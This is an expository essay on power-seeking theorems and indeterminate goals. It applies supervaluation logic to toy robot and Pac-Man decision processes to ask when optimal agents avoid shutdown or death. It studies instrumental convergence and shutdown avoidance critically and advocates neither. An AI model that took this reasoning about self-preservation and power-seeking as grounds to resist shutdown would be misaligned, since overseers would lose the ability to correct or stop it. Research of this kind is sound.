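# Power-seeking theorems and indeterminate goals: what holds for most reward functions and what holds for all

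## Agents without a settled final goal, and truth under every admissible goal

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that, in certain environments, staying alive or keeping options open is the best choice under most of the goals an agent could have. They grew out of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals. Critics, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, replied that people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make power-seeking optimal for most goals, without assuming that the agent has human instincts.

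Theorems about "most goals" are harder to interpret when an agent's goal is unsettled than when the agent has one goal that nobody knows. A goal is unsettled when everything true of the agent fits several goals equally well. Under a strict standard from philosophical logic, a prediction about such an agent is true only if it holds under every goal that the facts allow. The published work on the theorems does not seem to apply this standard. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closest. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but doubts how much it predicts, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its goals.

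### A small decision process

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes, which are models of step-by-step choice in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. In an invented example, a robot at a charging dock can either shut down permanently or roll into a hallway. From the hallway it must enter a library or a workshop, and it never leaves the room it enters.

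The dock, the hallway, the two rooms and being off are the *states*. Shutting down, going on and the two turns are *actions*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's final goal, which is what the agent pursues for its own sake. The robot collects the reward of its current state at every step, without end, so the model needs a *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At a discount rate of ½, a reward one step away counts for half and one two steps away for a quarter. A policy is *optimal* for a reward function and a discount rate if no other policy collects a larger discounted total.

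Every policy collects the dock's reward at the start, so that reward drops out of the comparison. At a discount rate of ½, shutting down adds ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which comes to exactly 1, times the reward for being off. Going on adds half the reward of the hallway plus half the reward of the better room. The robot's choice at the dock therefore turns on whether

R(off) is larger or smaller than ½ R(hallway) + ½ max{R(library), R(workshop)}.

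Four goals show the possible outcomes.

| Goal | Rewards | Shutting down | Going on | Optimal at the dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library goal | 1 for the library, 0 elsewhere | 0 | ½ | go on |
| Workshop goal | 1 for the workshop, 0 elsewhere | 0 | ½ | go on |
| Off goal | 1 for being off, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0 | shut down |
| Avoidance goal | 0 for the workshop, 1 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | either |

The best action depends on the discount rate as well as the rewards. Suppose being off has a reward of 0.6, the library 1 and everything else 0. At a discount rate of ½, shutting down is worth 0.6 to the robot and going on is worth 0.5, so it does best to shut down. At a rate of 0.9, which gives the distant future far more weight, going on is better, by 8.1 to 5.4. An agent with an unsettled discount rate can therefore be as hard to predict as one with unsettled rewards.

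### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the informal idea behind the theorems its standard wording. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. If so, an observer can infer very little about an agent's final goal from the fact that it is intelligent. Some prediction is still possible under his second thesis, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", he writes, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

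His first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. The robot with the library goal has a reason to stay on only because it can't get to the library while it is off.

An action can raise the chance of achieving a goal without being the best thing to do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes Bostrom's claim about what would help agents from his claim about what they will do, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorems partly avoid this objection because they concern optimal action,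 and a reward function can in principle include everything an agent cares about. But the function must then include the agent's scruples, and not only the part of its goal about the library.

### Truth under every way of being precise

The strict standard comes from work on sentences that seem to be neither true nor false. In *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, van Fraassen (1966) discusses sentences containing names that refer to nothing. One of his examples is "Pegasus has a white hind leg", which he says he can find no plausible reason to call true or false. He assigns such sentences truth-values arbitrarily, in every possible way, works out the compound sentences as usual each time, and keeps only the results common to all the assignments. He calls the outcome a *supervaluation*. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" is true on some assignments and false on others, so the supervaluation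 gives it no truth-value, but "Pegasus has a white hind leg or it does not" is true on all of them and therefore counts as true. Van Fraassen shows that all the theorems of classical logic remain logical truths despite the truth-value gaps.

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) applies the same idea to vague words, whose meaning is incomplete. Fine invents a predicate "nice" with two rules: a number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. The rules don't settle whether 14 is nice, so someone could complete them either way without breaking them. A completion that respects the rules is an *admissible precisification*. One that declared 20 not to be nice would be inadmissible, because it overturns a settled case. A sentence is *super-true* if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, *super-false* if it is false on every such way, and *indeterminate* otherwise.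 On Fine's account, a vague sentence is true if it is super-true. He likens this rule to a refusal to be pedantic, because we can call a sentence true without settling its meaning if it would be true however we settled it.

Fine argues against adding "indefinite" as a third truth-value, using the example of a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the border puts the blob on both sides of it. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" also has two indefinite parts, but it is indefinite. So the values of the parts do not determine the value of the whole, which also depends on how the borders move together. Fine calls such links between borderline sentences *penumbral connection*.

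On this account, an "or" sentence can be true although neither half is, which seems odd. If "Herbert is bald or Herbert is not bald" is true, it seems that one half must be true, and then Herbert is not a borderline case after all. Fine grants that this objection has force, but he answers that it confuses two notions of truth. One half is true on any single precisification, but which half varies between precisifications, and a sentence is true outright only if it is true on all of them. Ambiguous sentences behave in the same way. If John went to the river bank, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both readings of "bank", although neither half is.

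Not everyone accepts supervaluation. A *primer on vagueness*, posted to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, presents it alongside the view that every vague word has an exact cut-off which nobody can know. According to the primer, most theorists find that alternative far-fetched. *The possibility of vagueness* (Fine, 2017) proposes a different approach from the one Fine defended in 1975. But the standard requires only two things from supervaluation, a set of precise candidates and a reason to discount any verdict on which they disagree.

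### From words to goals

For an agent, the candidates can be reward functions. Hájek and Smithson (2012), in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, give a reason to think that an agent's state of mind could be indeterminate in this way. They assume a version of interpretivism on which a mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that best make sense of the agent's dispositions to behave. Several probability functions may do this equally well, in which case the agent's degrees of belief are indeterminate. Their conclusion is about belief, but the reasoning seems to extend to goals because the set also includes utility functions. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, likewise allows for utilities that no single number accurately characterises.

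Rinard (2015), in *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, applies supervaluation to choice by an agent whose beliefs can be represented only by a set of probability functions. An action is determinately permissible if every function in the set permits it, and if the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. Karge (2021) reports Seamus Bradley's objection that some accounts of imprecise probability undermine a central motivation for having imprecise probabilities, and modifies the supervaluationist approach to meet it. The same logic can be used with reward functions in place of probability functions and prediction in place of permissibility, but this does not settle the dispute, which is about how to represent belief.

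A reward function is *admissible* if the facts about the agent allow it as a way of making the agent's goal precise. What determines the admissible set is a hard question for trained systems, which we set aside for now. Suppose that the library goal and the workshop goal are the only admissible goals for the robot, and that the robot acts optimally. "It will go on from the dock" is then true under every admissible goal. "It will end up in the library" is true under one and false under the other, so it is indeterminate, and the same holds for the workshop. "It will end up in the library or the workshop" is true under both, although neither half is. If the off goal is also admissible, "It will go on" becomes indeterminate, and little about the choice at the dock is true under every admissible goal beyond "it will go on or it will not".

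The same goes for "the agent will acquire resources or it will not". That sentence is super-true of every agent because logic alone makes it true under each goal, so it is no evidence that the agent's goals converge on anything. A disjunction is informative only when it excludes a real possibility, as "the library or the workshop" excludes the agent being off.

Penumbral connection also carries over, and it affects what we can predict about the robot. It is unsettled whether the library is worth 1 or 0 to the robot, and the same is true of the workshop, but every admissible goal makes at least one of the rooms worth reaching. Treating the two values as independent would add a goal on which both rooms are worth 0, and on that goal continuing is no better than shutting down. An admissible set consists of complete goals, so a link that all of them share can support a prediction even while each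 individual reward is unsettled.

A supervaluationist verdict of "indeterminate" means that the robot's goal, so far as it has one, does not support a prediction about which of two rooms it will enter. The robot will still turn one way or the other, and which way it turns will be a plain fact. Once it has turned, candidate goals must also fit that behaviour, so the admissible set may shrink. The boundary of the set may also be vague. Fine holds that most vague words are also vague about which cases are borderline, and it may likewise be unsettled whether some far-fetched goal is admissible. If so, it is also unsettled whether a prediction that fails only under that goal is true under every admissible goal.

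### Unknown goals, unsettled goals and divided agents

An unsettled goal differs from an unknown one. In a paper on instrumental convergence, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose intrinsic desires are unknown to us. Sia may still have definite desires, and probability is the right tool for reasoning about such an agent. An observer who gives the library goal a probability of 0.9 and the off goal 0.1 should expect the robot to go on with probability 0.9. Turner and colleagues let a probability distribution over reward functions represent prior beliefs about an agent, but they add that their results do not depend on such uncertainty and apply equally when the reward function is known.

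If there is no fact about which goal the robot has, the figure of 0.9 is neither right nor wrong. One could still put weights on the admissible goals and report that goals with nine tenths of the weight favour going on. But this describes the set, and it becomes a forecast only with a further argument that connects the weights to behaviour. Fine illustrates the difference between unknown and unsettled with an invented predicate, "nice", for numbers. He defines a second, sharp version that applies to exactly the numbers above 15, and remarks that "there are infinitely many nice twin primes", read in this sense, may be impossible to decide but is certainly not vague. More mathematics might settle that claim, but it cannot settle whether 14 is nice in the first sense, because the rules for that sense do not cover 14. Anyone who believes that vague words have hidden cut-offs could likewise hold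 that a single true goal always exists beyond the reach of the evidence. Every apparently unsettled goal would then be an unknown one, and probability would apply to it.

An agent with an unsettled goal is easy to confuse with a divided agent, which has several rankings of its options and prefers one option to another only when all the rankings agree. The divided agent's preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. The paper *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) describes a similar agent, whose beliefs form a set of probabilities and who gives up the axiom that any two options can be compared. Suppose the divided agent's two rankings come from the library goal and the off goal. It is then a determinate fact that the agent has no preference between shutting down and going on.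 If an agent's goal is instead unsettled between these two, "exactly one of these actions is optimal" is super-true, but there is no answer as to which one. The divided agent raises its own problems about rational choice, and the power-seeking theorems do not address it directly because they assume a complete ranking each time.

### An optimal choice and the only optimal choice

The avoidance goal in the table produces a tie. A robot that cares only about staying out of the workshop does equally well by shutting down and by going on to the library, so going on is optimal but not uniquely optimal. Turner and colleagues count an action as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it, so two rival actions can both be optimal under the same reward function. For some purposes, they exclude courses of action that are never uniquely optimal. One example is moving back and forth forever between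 two states when the agent could stay in either. An agent that values both states equally does just as well by alternating, but no reward function makes alternating the only optimal choice.

The difference matters a great deal for prediction. If the library goal and the avoidance goal are the admissible ones, "going on is an optimal choice" is true under both, but "going on is the only optimal choice" is true only under the library goal. The weaker claim doesn't justify predicting that the robot will go on unless the observer also knows how it breaks ties. It guarantees only that going on will never be a mistake by the robot's own standards. Many results about power hold only in the weaker form.

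The stronger form fails if even one admissible reward function gives every state the same number. Every policy is optimal under that function, so in any environment that offers a choice, no action is the only optimal one under every admissible goal. An observer who responds to ignorance by admitting every possible reward function therefore cannot make strict predictions about the agent's choices in any environment, because such predictions require some facts about the agent.

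### Some goals, most goals, every goal

Writers on instrumental convergence have used quantifiers loosely. In his official statement of the thesis, Bostrom writes "a wide range of final goals", but in the sentence introducing it he writes "almost any final goal". In later versions collected by Thorstad, Adam Bales and colleagues write "wide variety", Leonard Dung writes "wide range", and Richard Ngo and Bales write "almost any". None of these phrases means "every", and a wide range need not even be a majority of goals.

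The weakest claim is that *some* goal favours an action. One suitable reward function proves it, and the off goal already shows that a perfectly rational robot might shut itself down. A claim about *most* goals needs a way of counting, since there are infinitely many reward functions. Turner and colleagues count by taking one reward function at a time and shuffling its rewards among the states. Of the five goals in the robot's world that reward exactly one state, three (the hallway, the library and the workshop) favour going on, one favours shutting down, and the one that rewards only the dock is a tie. A claim about *every* admissible goal needs no counting. A single admissible exception disproves it, however strange, and inadmissible goals are irrelevant.

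"Every" implies "most", and "most" implies "some", when all three range over the same finite, non-empty set of goals. But the theorems count variants drawn from all possible reward functions, while the standard for an unsettled goal considers only the admissible ones. A result about most variants therefore doesn't establish what holds under every admissible goal, or vice versa. Suppose the robot's admissible goals are the off goal and a variant that also gives the library a reward of ½. Under the first, shutting down is worth 1 and going on is worth 0. Under the second, the values are 1 and ¼. This robot will shut down under every admissible goal, although only one of the five single-state goals favours doing so. If the admissible goals are instead the library goal and the off goal, the prediction is indeterminate, even though the same majority of single-state goals favours going on.

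Thorstad makes a related objection to the theorems. He argues that how an agent would behave if its rewards were shuffled tells us little about how it will behave, since "this agent maximizes her values and not involutions thereof" (an involution here is a shuffle that swaps states in pairs). He suggests that the theorems are most naturally read as showing that an agent with shutdown-seeking values is lucky to have them and could easily have ended up with others. If the agent has one unknown goal, an observer could reply with evidence about which goals training tends to produce, and use it to turn a result about most reward functions into a probability. That reply is not enough if the agent's goal is unsettled, because the shuffled variants bear on such an agent only if they are among its admissible goals, and whether they are depends on facts about the agent that we can't learn by counting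 reward functions.

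## Pac-Man: counting the goals that favour survival

Pac-Man is an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets and loses if a ghost catches him. Turner and colleagues use it to illustrate their main theorem. They keep the rules of movement but let any reward function replace the score, and they consider a moment when a ghost will kill Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes another way, he can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. They show that most reward functions then make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them don't resemble the game's scoring system.

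The full game is too large to count by hand, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces it to three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or at an apple. Each ending lasts forever, and his goal is a *utility function* that assigns a number to each ending. Scoring only the endings corresponds to a discount rate so close to 1 that the few steps before the ending no longer matter. In that limit, the robot at the charging dock has the same choice, where being off corresponds to being killed by the ghost and the two rooms correspond to the two fruits.

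### Three endings and six goals

Suppose Pac-Man's goal gives a reward of 10 to one ending, 5 to another and 0 to the third. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the three endings.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Two of these goals favour death and four favour a fruit, because two of the three outcomes that can be assigned the 10 are fruits. The result doesn't depend on any particular feature of ghosts or cherries.

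Goals with repeated utilities have fewer variants. If the utilities are 10, 0 and 0, there are three variants, one for each position of the 10. Death is best in one of them, and a fruit is best in the other two. Utilities of 10, 10 and 0 also give three variants. In one, both fruits get 10, so surviving is best. In the other two, death and one fruit get 10, so dying and surviving tie, and no variant makes death the only best ending. A goal that gives all three endings the same utility has only itself as a variant. Turner and Tadepalli tabulate only the case of 10, 5 and 0, but the same method gives the others.

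### Orbits and majorities

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can make by reassigning its numbers among the states. The six goals in the table form one orbit. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. There are infinitely many reward functions, but each orbit is finite if the environment is, so we can count the reward functions in it. An orbit over three endings has at most six members.

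Turner and colleagues define "most" by holding a vote in each orbit. Option B beats option A for most reward functions if, in every orbit,

(number of variants under which B does strictly better) ≥ (number of variants under which A does strictly better).

This is an *orbit majority*. Variants that favour neither side are not counted, and an even split is enough. If the game had one fruit instead of two, every orbit would split evenly, so in this sense most goals would favour fruit and most would also favour death. To exclude such ties, Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which the reverse claim fails, meaning that in at least one orbit more variants favour B than favour the alternative. This need not hold in every orbit, since a goal that values all endings equally has no variants that favour either side.

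Their main result, Theorem 6.13, concerns where an agent ends up if it maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. Any policy eventually settles into some pattern, which one can describe by the share of time that the agent spends in each state. An agent that stays at the apple spends its whole time there, and an agent that alternates between two states spends half its time in each. Turner and colleagues call such a description a *recurrent state distribution*. The theorem compares two sets of these patterns, D and D′, that are available from the agent's current state, and it has two conditions:

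- D contains a copy of D′, which means that some way of swapping states in pairs turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D.
- No pattern outside D and D′ that could be uniquely best for some reward function shares a state with a pattern inside them.

If both conditions hold, D beats D′ for most reward functions. One set beats the other on a variant of a reward function if it contains an optimal pattern and the other doesn't. If D also contains a pattern that lies outside the copy and is uniquely best for some reward function, then it is false that D′ beats D for most reward functions.

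In the small game, D′ contains only death and D contains the two fruits. Swapping death with the cherry turns D′ into part of D, and the apple is left over. There are no other patterns, so the second condition holds automatically.

An invented example shows why the theorem needs that second condition. Pac-Man stands in a corridor, from which he must either jump into a pit for good or enter a room. Once in the room, he can stay or step back into the corridor. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 6 and 0 to the three places. The pit is best in three of them, staying in the room in two, and alternating between room and corridor in one. Staying in the room is best less often than the pit, even though swapping the pit with the room turns "end up in the pit" into "stay in the room", because alternating also includes the room. For example, if the pit is worth 6, the room 0 and the corridor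 10, the pit is best because alternating averages only 5. After the swap, the room is worth 6 but alternating averages 8, so staying in the room is not best.

Suppose an agent could stay forever in a certain state and could also stay forever in at least one other. By Corollary 6.14, most reward functions then favour ending up somewhere other than the first state, and if there is a third such state, the reverse claim fails. For Pac-Man, the first state is "game over". He can't leave it, so he can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. This doesn't hold for states that an agent can leave. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot could idle in the middle of a room. The corollary implies that optimal robots tend not to stay on that spot for good, though they may well pass over it.

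The corollary applies to the cherry as much as to death. Four of the six goals in the table favour ending up somewhere other than the cherry, and four favour somewhere other than the apple. Fewer goals favour death than survival only because death is a single ending compared with all the others together, and the same would be true of any other single ending.

The proof starts with a variant under which death alone is best and swaps the numbers for death and the cherry. The cherry now has the highest number, so the new variant favours fruit. Repeating the swap restores the original variant, so two different death-favouring variants can't produce the same fruit-favouring one. There are therefore at least as many fruit-favouring variants as death-favouring ones. In the table, the swap pairs (10, 5, 0) with (5, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) with (0, 10, 5). Swapping death with the apple instead gives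 the two remaining fruit-favouring variants, so together the swaps prove a majority of two to one.

Turner and colleagues asked whether many such exchanges would guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that they do. If n exchanges all work and never produce the same variant twice, then in every orbit the variants that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least n to 1, so survival is at least as good as death for at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit.

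### Every orbit, most variants

In the theorem, "every" applies to orbits and "most" applies to the variants inside an orbit. Each reward function has an orbit, so whatever an agent's goal is, most reshufflings of that goal favour survival, or at least as many do as favour death. The theorem does not determine whether the goal itself favours survival or death.

A Pac-Man whose goal is the first row of the table does best by walking into the ghost. The theorem is still true of him, because four of the six goals in his orbit favour fruit. "Most variants of his goal favour survival" holds for each goal with a single best ending, so it is super-true of any Pac-Man whose admissible goals are all of that kind, however unsettled his goal is. But "His goal favours survival" is super-false if the facts about him leave only the first two rows admissible.

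The theorem is then informative about the maze, though seemingly not about the agent. Removing a fruit would shrink the majority and adding one would increase it, whatever Pac-Man wanted. The theorem is therefore more informative than a logical truth such as "he will survive or he won't", which holds in every maze.

### How many variants favour death

The exact split is easy to work out for any game of this type. Suppose there are d endings and that A is the set of endings in which Pac-Man dies, with |A| members. If a goal has a single best ending, then shuffling its numbers sends the highest one to each ending equally often. It lands on a death in a fraction

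|A| / d

of the variants. The ranking of the other endings makes no difference, which is why 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 0 both give death one third.

Ties at the top change the count. If k endings are equally best, death wins outright only when all k of the top numbers land on deaths, which happens in a fraction

|A|/d × (|A| − 1)/(d − 1) × … (k factors)

of the variants. The fraction falls to zero as soon as k is larger than |A|, because there are then too few deaths to hold all the top numbers. An orbit therefore contains a variant that strictly favours death exactly when the number of tied best endings is at most |A|. The goal with utilities 10, 10 and 0 has two best endings and the game has one death, so none of its variants makes death the only best choice.

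In an earlier blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets For Optimal Policies*, Turner considers a choice in which dying leads to 2 possible endings and living leads to 51. The 51 endings have room for 25 separate copies of the 2 deaths, so the n/(n + 1) bound guarantees survival in at least 25/26 of every orbit, about 96.15 per cent. He conjectured, without having worked through the combinatorics, that the true guarantee is slightly better and depends directly on the ratio of the two numbers. The formulas above prove this in the simple case where only the endings carry utility. Death is strictly better in at most 2/53 of any orbit, because every factor after the first is at most 1, so survival is at least as good in at least 51/53 of it, about 96.23 per cent.

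If one of 1,000 endings is death, a goal with a single best ending has only one variant in a thousand that favours death. The fraction falls as the number of endings rises, but it never reaches zero. One thousandth of an orbit can still be a very large number of goals. If all 1,000 utilities differ, 999 factorial of the variants favour death, a number with 2,565 digits.

The shuffling in the original theorem also moves rewards to and from states that Pac-Man only passes through. If all the rewards differ, the fraction is still |A|/d, because each ending is equally likely to get the highest reward among the endings. But for goals with ties, this shuffling makes variants that favour death easier to find. If two rewards are tied for highest, the shuffling can assign one to death and the other to a stretch of corridor, which leaves death as the only best place to end up.

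### Why a closed set cannot be unanimous

A set of goals is *closed under permutation* if it contains every variant of each of its members. The set of all possible reward functions is closed, and so is any single orbit. Suppose that Pac-Man's admissible goals form a closed set, and that at least one of them has a single best ending. The set then also contains a variant of that goal that gives the top number to death, and under that variant Pac-Man does best by dying. "Surviving is optimal" is therefore not super-true. It is not super-false either, because another variant gives the top number to a fruit. The claim is therefore indeterminate, however many endings there are.

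This derivation from the published counts does not seem to appear in the literature on the theorems. It shows that the condition that guarantees the majority also guarantees an exception, so the strict standard cannot be met. The swap argument pairs each death-favouring goal with a survival-favouring one, but that partner counts as a possible goal only if the set of possible goals is closed under the swap. If the set is closed, applying the swap in reverse to a goal under which the cherry is best gives another possible goal, under which death is best.

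The result is stronger for the claim that survival is the *only* optimal choice. That claim is never super-true for a non-empty closed set, because every goal has at least one best ending, and some variant of the goal makes death a best ending, either alone or in a tie. This still holds if we exclude the goal that gives everything the same value, as long as the rest of the set is closed.

The weaker claim, that survival is *an* optimal choice, can be super-true for a closed set, but only if every goal in the set has more tied best endings than there are deaths. Coarse goals meet this condition. Suppose exactly 500 of the 1,000 endings satisfy Pac-Man's goal and he is indifferent among them. Death is then never the only best ending under any variant of the goal, but it is one of the 500 satisfactory endings under half of the variants, and under those his survival depends on how he breaks ties.

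Turner and Tadepalli also allow for sets that are not closed. If only some parameters are plausible, they count only the plausible members of the orbit, and their majority result requires the swapped versions to be plausible too. Unanimity becomes possible once some swaps lead outside the set. Suppose the facts about Pac-Man settle that death is the worst ending for him, but not how he ranks the fruits. Swapping fruits with each other then always produces an admissible goal, but swapping death with the cherry does not. "He survives" is therefore super-true, while "he ends up at the cherry" is indeterminate. The prediction that he survives rests on the fact that he ranks death last, so it would be just as secure with one fruit as with a thousand.

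### Is a large majority nearly enough?

One could object that the strict standard is too demanding. If 999 out of 1,000 variants favour survival, it seems pedantic to give "he will survive" the same verdict as a sentence that is true on half of them. Some philosophers of vagueness share this objection to supervaluation and have proposed measuring how close an indeterminate sentence comes to being true.

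Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, credits the idea in various forms to David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington. In the version he develops, a sentence that is true on 90 per cent of the admissible precisifications is 0.9 determinate. "Harry is bald" might be 0.5 determinate now and less determinate ten years ago, when he had more hair. Logical truths always have the value 1 and contradictions the value 0. This avoids an awkward feature of standard fuzzy logic, in which "Harry is bald and not bald" can have an intermediate value. If the admissible set in Pac-Man is one orbit, "survival is best" is 2/3 determinate in the small game and 0.999 determinate in the game with 1,000 endings.

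Williams contrasts two views of how an observer should respond to a value of 0.999. On the view he explores, a person's confidence in a sentence should match its degree of determinacy, so an observer should be almost certain that survival best serves Pac-Man's goal. On the other, which he attributes to Hartry Field, anyone who believes that a sentence is indeterminate should reject both it and its negation, however large the majority in its favour. Even on the first view, the observer is confident only about what the goal favours, and would still need a link between the goal and behaviour to predict what Pac-Man will do.

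Sentences can also each have a high degree while their conjunction has a low one. In the game with 1,000 endings, "he will not end up at this one" has a degree of 0.999 for every ending, because Corollary 6.14 treats them all alike. The conjunction of all 1,000 sentences has a degree of 0, since he must end up at one of them. Williams finds a related failure in the logic he builds on degrees, where two conclusions can each follow from the same premises although their conjunction does not. By contrast, if two sentences are true under every admissible goal, so is their conjunction.

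Turner and colleagues warn of a similar problem in one of their own environments. Most variants rank the first of three states below the second on their measure of power, and most rank the second below the third. Most variants need not agree with both rankings, because the two majorities may consist of different goals. This problem does not arise when a single group of variants supports all the claims. Turner points out that if 99.99 per cent of the variants of a goal make every death strictly worse than some way of surviving, those same variants favour avoiding death in every situation where the agent can still avoid it. Separate majorities against individual endings would not be enough to support that whole series of predictions.

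Kamp himself seems to have had doubts about measuring by proportion. Kennedy (2006) reports in a seminar handout, *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth*, that Kamp defined a sentence's degree of truth as a probability over ways of completing its meaning. According to Kennedy, Kamp considered two ways to analyse comparisons such as "Smith is cleverer than Jones". One compares the degrees to which "Smith is clever" and "Jones is clever" are true. The other requires that Smith is clever on every completion where Jones is, and also on some where Jones is not. Kamp preferred the second for words with several dimensions. If Smith is much better at mathematics and Jones is more quick-witted, comparing degrees could make Smith cleverer just because the gap in mathematics is larger, which Kamp found doubtful.

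The second method also works for goals and needs no weights. "He ends up at a fruit" is more nearly true than "he ends up at the cherry", because every goal that supports the cherry sentence also supports the fruit sentence, and some goals support only the fruit sentence. But the method cannot rank "he survives" above "he dies", because the goals that favour survival do not include those that favour death, however few those are. Calling survival nearly true because death-favouring goals are rare requires weighing the goals against each other.

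### How finely to divide the endings

The proportions depend on what counts as one ending. A commenter on Turner's post observed that splitting one outcome into two while leaving the others alone changes them. Suppose the small game has two ghosts, and we count death by the red ghost and death by the blue ghost as separate endings. Two endings are then deaths and two are fruits, so survival no longer has a majority. With three ghosts, 3/5 of the variants of a goal with a single best ending favour death, even though Pac-Man can do exactly what he could do before.

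This practical difficulty arises even in the original example, because the "game over" state in Turner and colleagues' version shows the final configuration of the maze. Each configuration in which a ghost can catch Pac-Man therefore counts as a separate death, and we have to compare the number of deaths with the number of ways to stay alive. At the moment they describe, the comparison is easy because going left leads to only one immediate death. But the counts still depend on how someone chooses to describe the states.

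In the post, Turner noted that the ratio stays the same if every outcome is split into the same number of finer ones, so one death against n ways of living gives the same result as two deaths against 2n. The commenter replied that descriptions rarely divide outcomes so evenly. If an observer knows one part of the world in detail and another only vaguely, the part known in detail contains more endings and dominates the count. Turner agreed, and called his remarks only the start of a theory.

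Truth under every admissible goal is much less sensitive to this split. A goal that does not distinguish between the two ghosts gives both deaths the same number, so whatever was best before the split remains best. The new exceptions come from closure, which adds goals that rank one death above the other whether or not any fact about Pac-Man suggests he might have that preference.

### Where the weights could come from

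Even if everyone agrees on the list of endings, one still has to explain why each variant should count equally. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that their talk of voting gives each member of an orbit the same weight, although some members may be "more empirically likely to be specified". They add in their discussion that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward seeking power where their conditions hold. They say we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that this may still be hard to do. When a commenter on his post asked about equal weights, Turner replied that he was making no claim about which variants people are likely to specify.

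If a goal is merely unknown, ignorance can justify equal weights. An observer with no reason to expect the 10 at the cherry rather than at death might reasonably treat the two as equally probable. Although there are infinitely many orbits, the chance that death is best is |A|/d however the weight is distributed between them, as long as the weights are equal inside each orbit and goals with ties at the top have no weight in total. If the goal is unsettled, ignorance cannot justify equal weights, so the equality would have to be a feature of the agent.

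Philosophers of vagueness have not agreed on a source for the weights either. Katz (2013), in *Measurement of Vague Predicates*, proposes using the proportion of permissible precisifications, but calls assigning exact numbers to vague sentences an open problem. Williams accepts simple counting when there are finitely many precisifications, is agnostic about whether it makes sense when there are infinitely many, and suggests other sources for particular applications. If the future is open, the weight of a set of possible histories could be the objective chance that one of them comes about. If a word's meaning is undecided, the weight of a set of interpretations could reflect how well they fit the facts that fix meaning. He expects any such construction to be philosophically controversial.

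Both suggestions have counterparts for goals. The counterpart of chance is the probability that a process such as training would produce an agent with a given goal. Once the process has produced an agent with no settled goal, those probabilities describe other agents that might have existed. The reward function that a designer writes is also distinct from the goal that results. In a note added to his post in May 2023, Turner calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. His reason is that reward functions are not goals and that rewards mainly adjust a system during training. So even good statistics about which reward functions people write would not directly give weights for the goals of the systems they train.

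The other counterpart is fit. On the interpretivist view of Hájek and Smithson, one could give more weight to goals that make better sense of the agent's dispositions. But goals in the same orbit usually fit very differently. If Pac-Man has turned away from ghosts a hundred times when fruit was available, a goal that ranks death highest fits his record badly, and swapping death and the cherry in that ranking gives a goal that fits it well. All the variants would fit equally well only if his dispositions did not depend on which ending is which, and it would then be doubtful that he has any goal about the endings.

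Unequal weights can reverse the result without contradicting the theorem. If each of the two death-favouring goals in the small game has a weight of 0.4 and each of the other four has a weight of 0.05, "survival is best" is true only to a degree of 0.2, even though four of the six goals favour survival. A reversal is harder in a bigger game. With one death among 1,000 endings, each death-favouring variant of a goal with a single best ending would need 999 times the weight of each of the others to bring the degree down to a half. This is probably the best reason to care about the size of a majority, since the result can withstand larger errors in the weights when the majority is larger. But a ratio of 999 to 1 is not implausible. If the evidence about an agent comes from training that consistently rewarded it for shutting down, the goals that favour shutdown could easily fit its dispositions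 that much better than the rest.

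## A fork between fewer and more options: POWER and the test for dominance

For Pac-Man, keeping options open meant having more endings to choose from. In most environments options are harder to count, because an agent may pass through states it dislikes on the way to one it wants, or keep moving between states instead of settling in one. Turner and colleagues therefore measure how much a state enables an agent to achieve. They call this measure POWER and introduce it with a small environment built around a fork. The same fork helps show what it would take for one action to be at least as good as another under every goal.

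### Visit distributions

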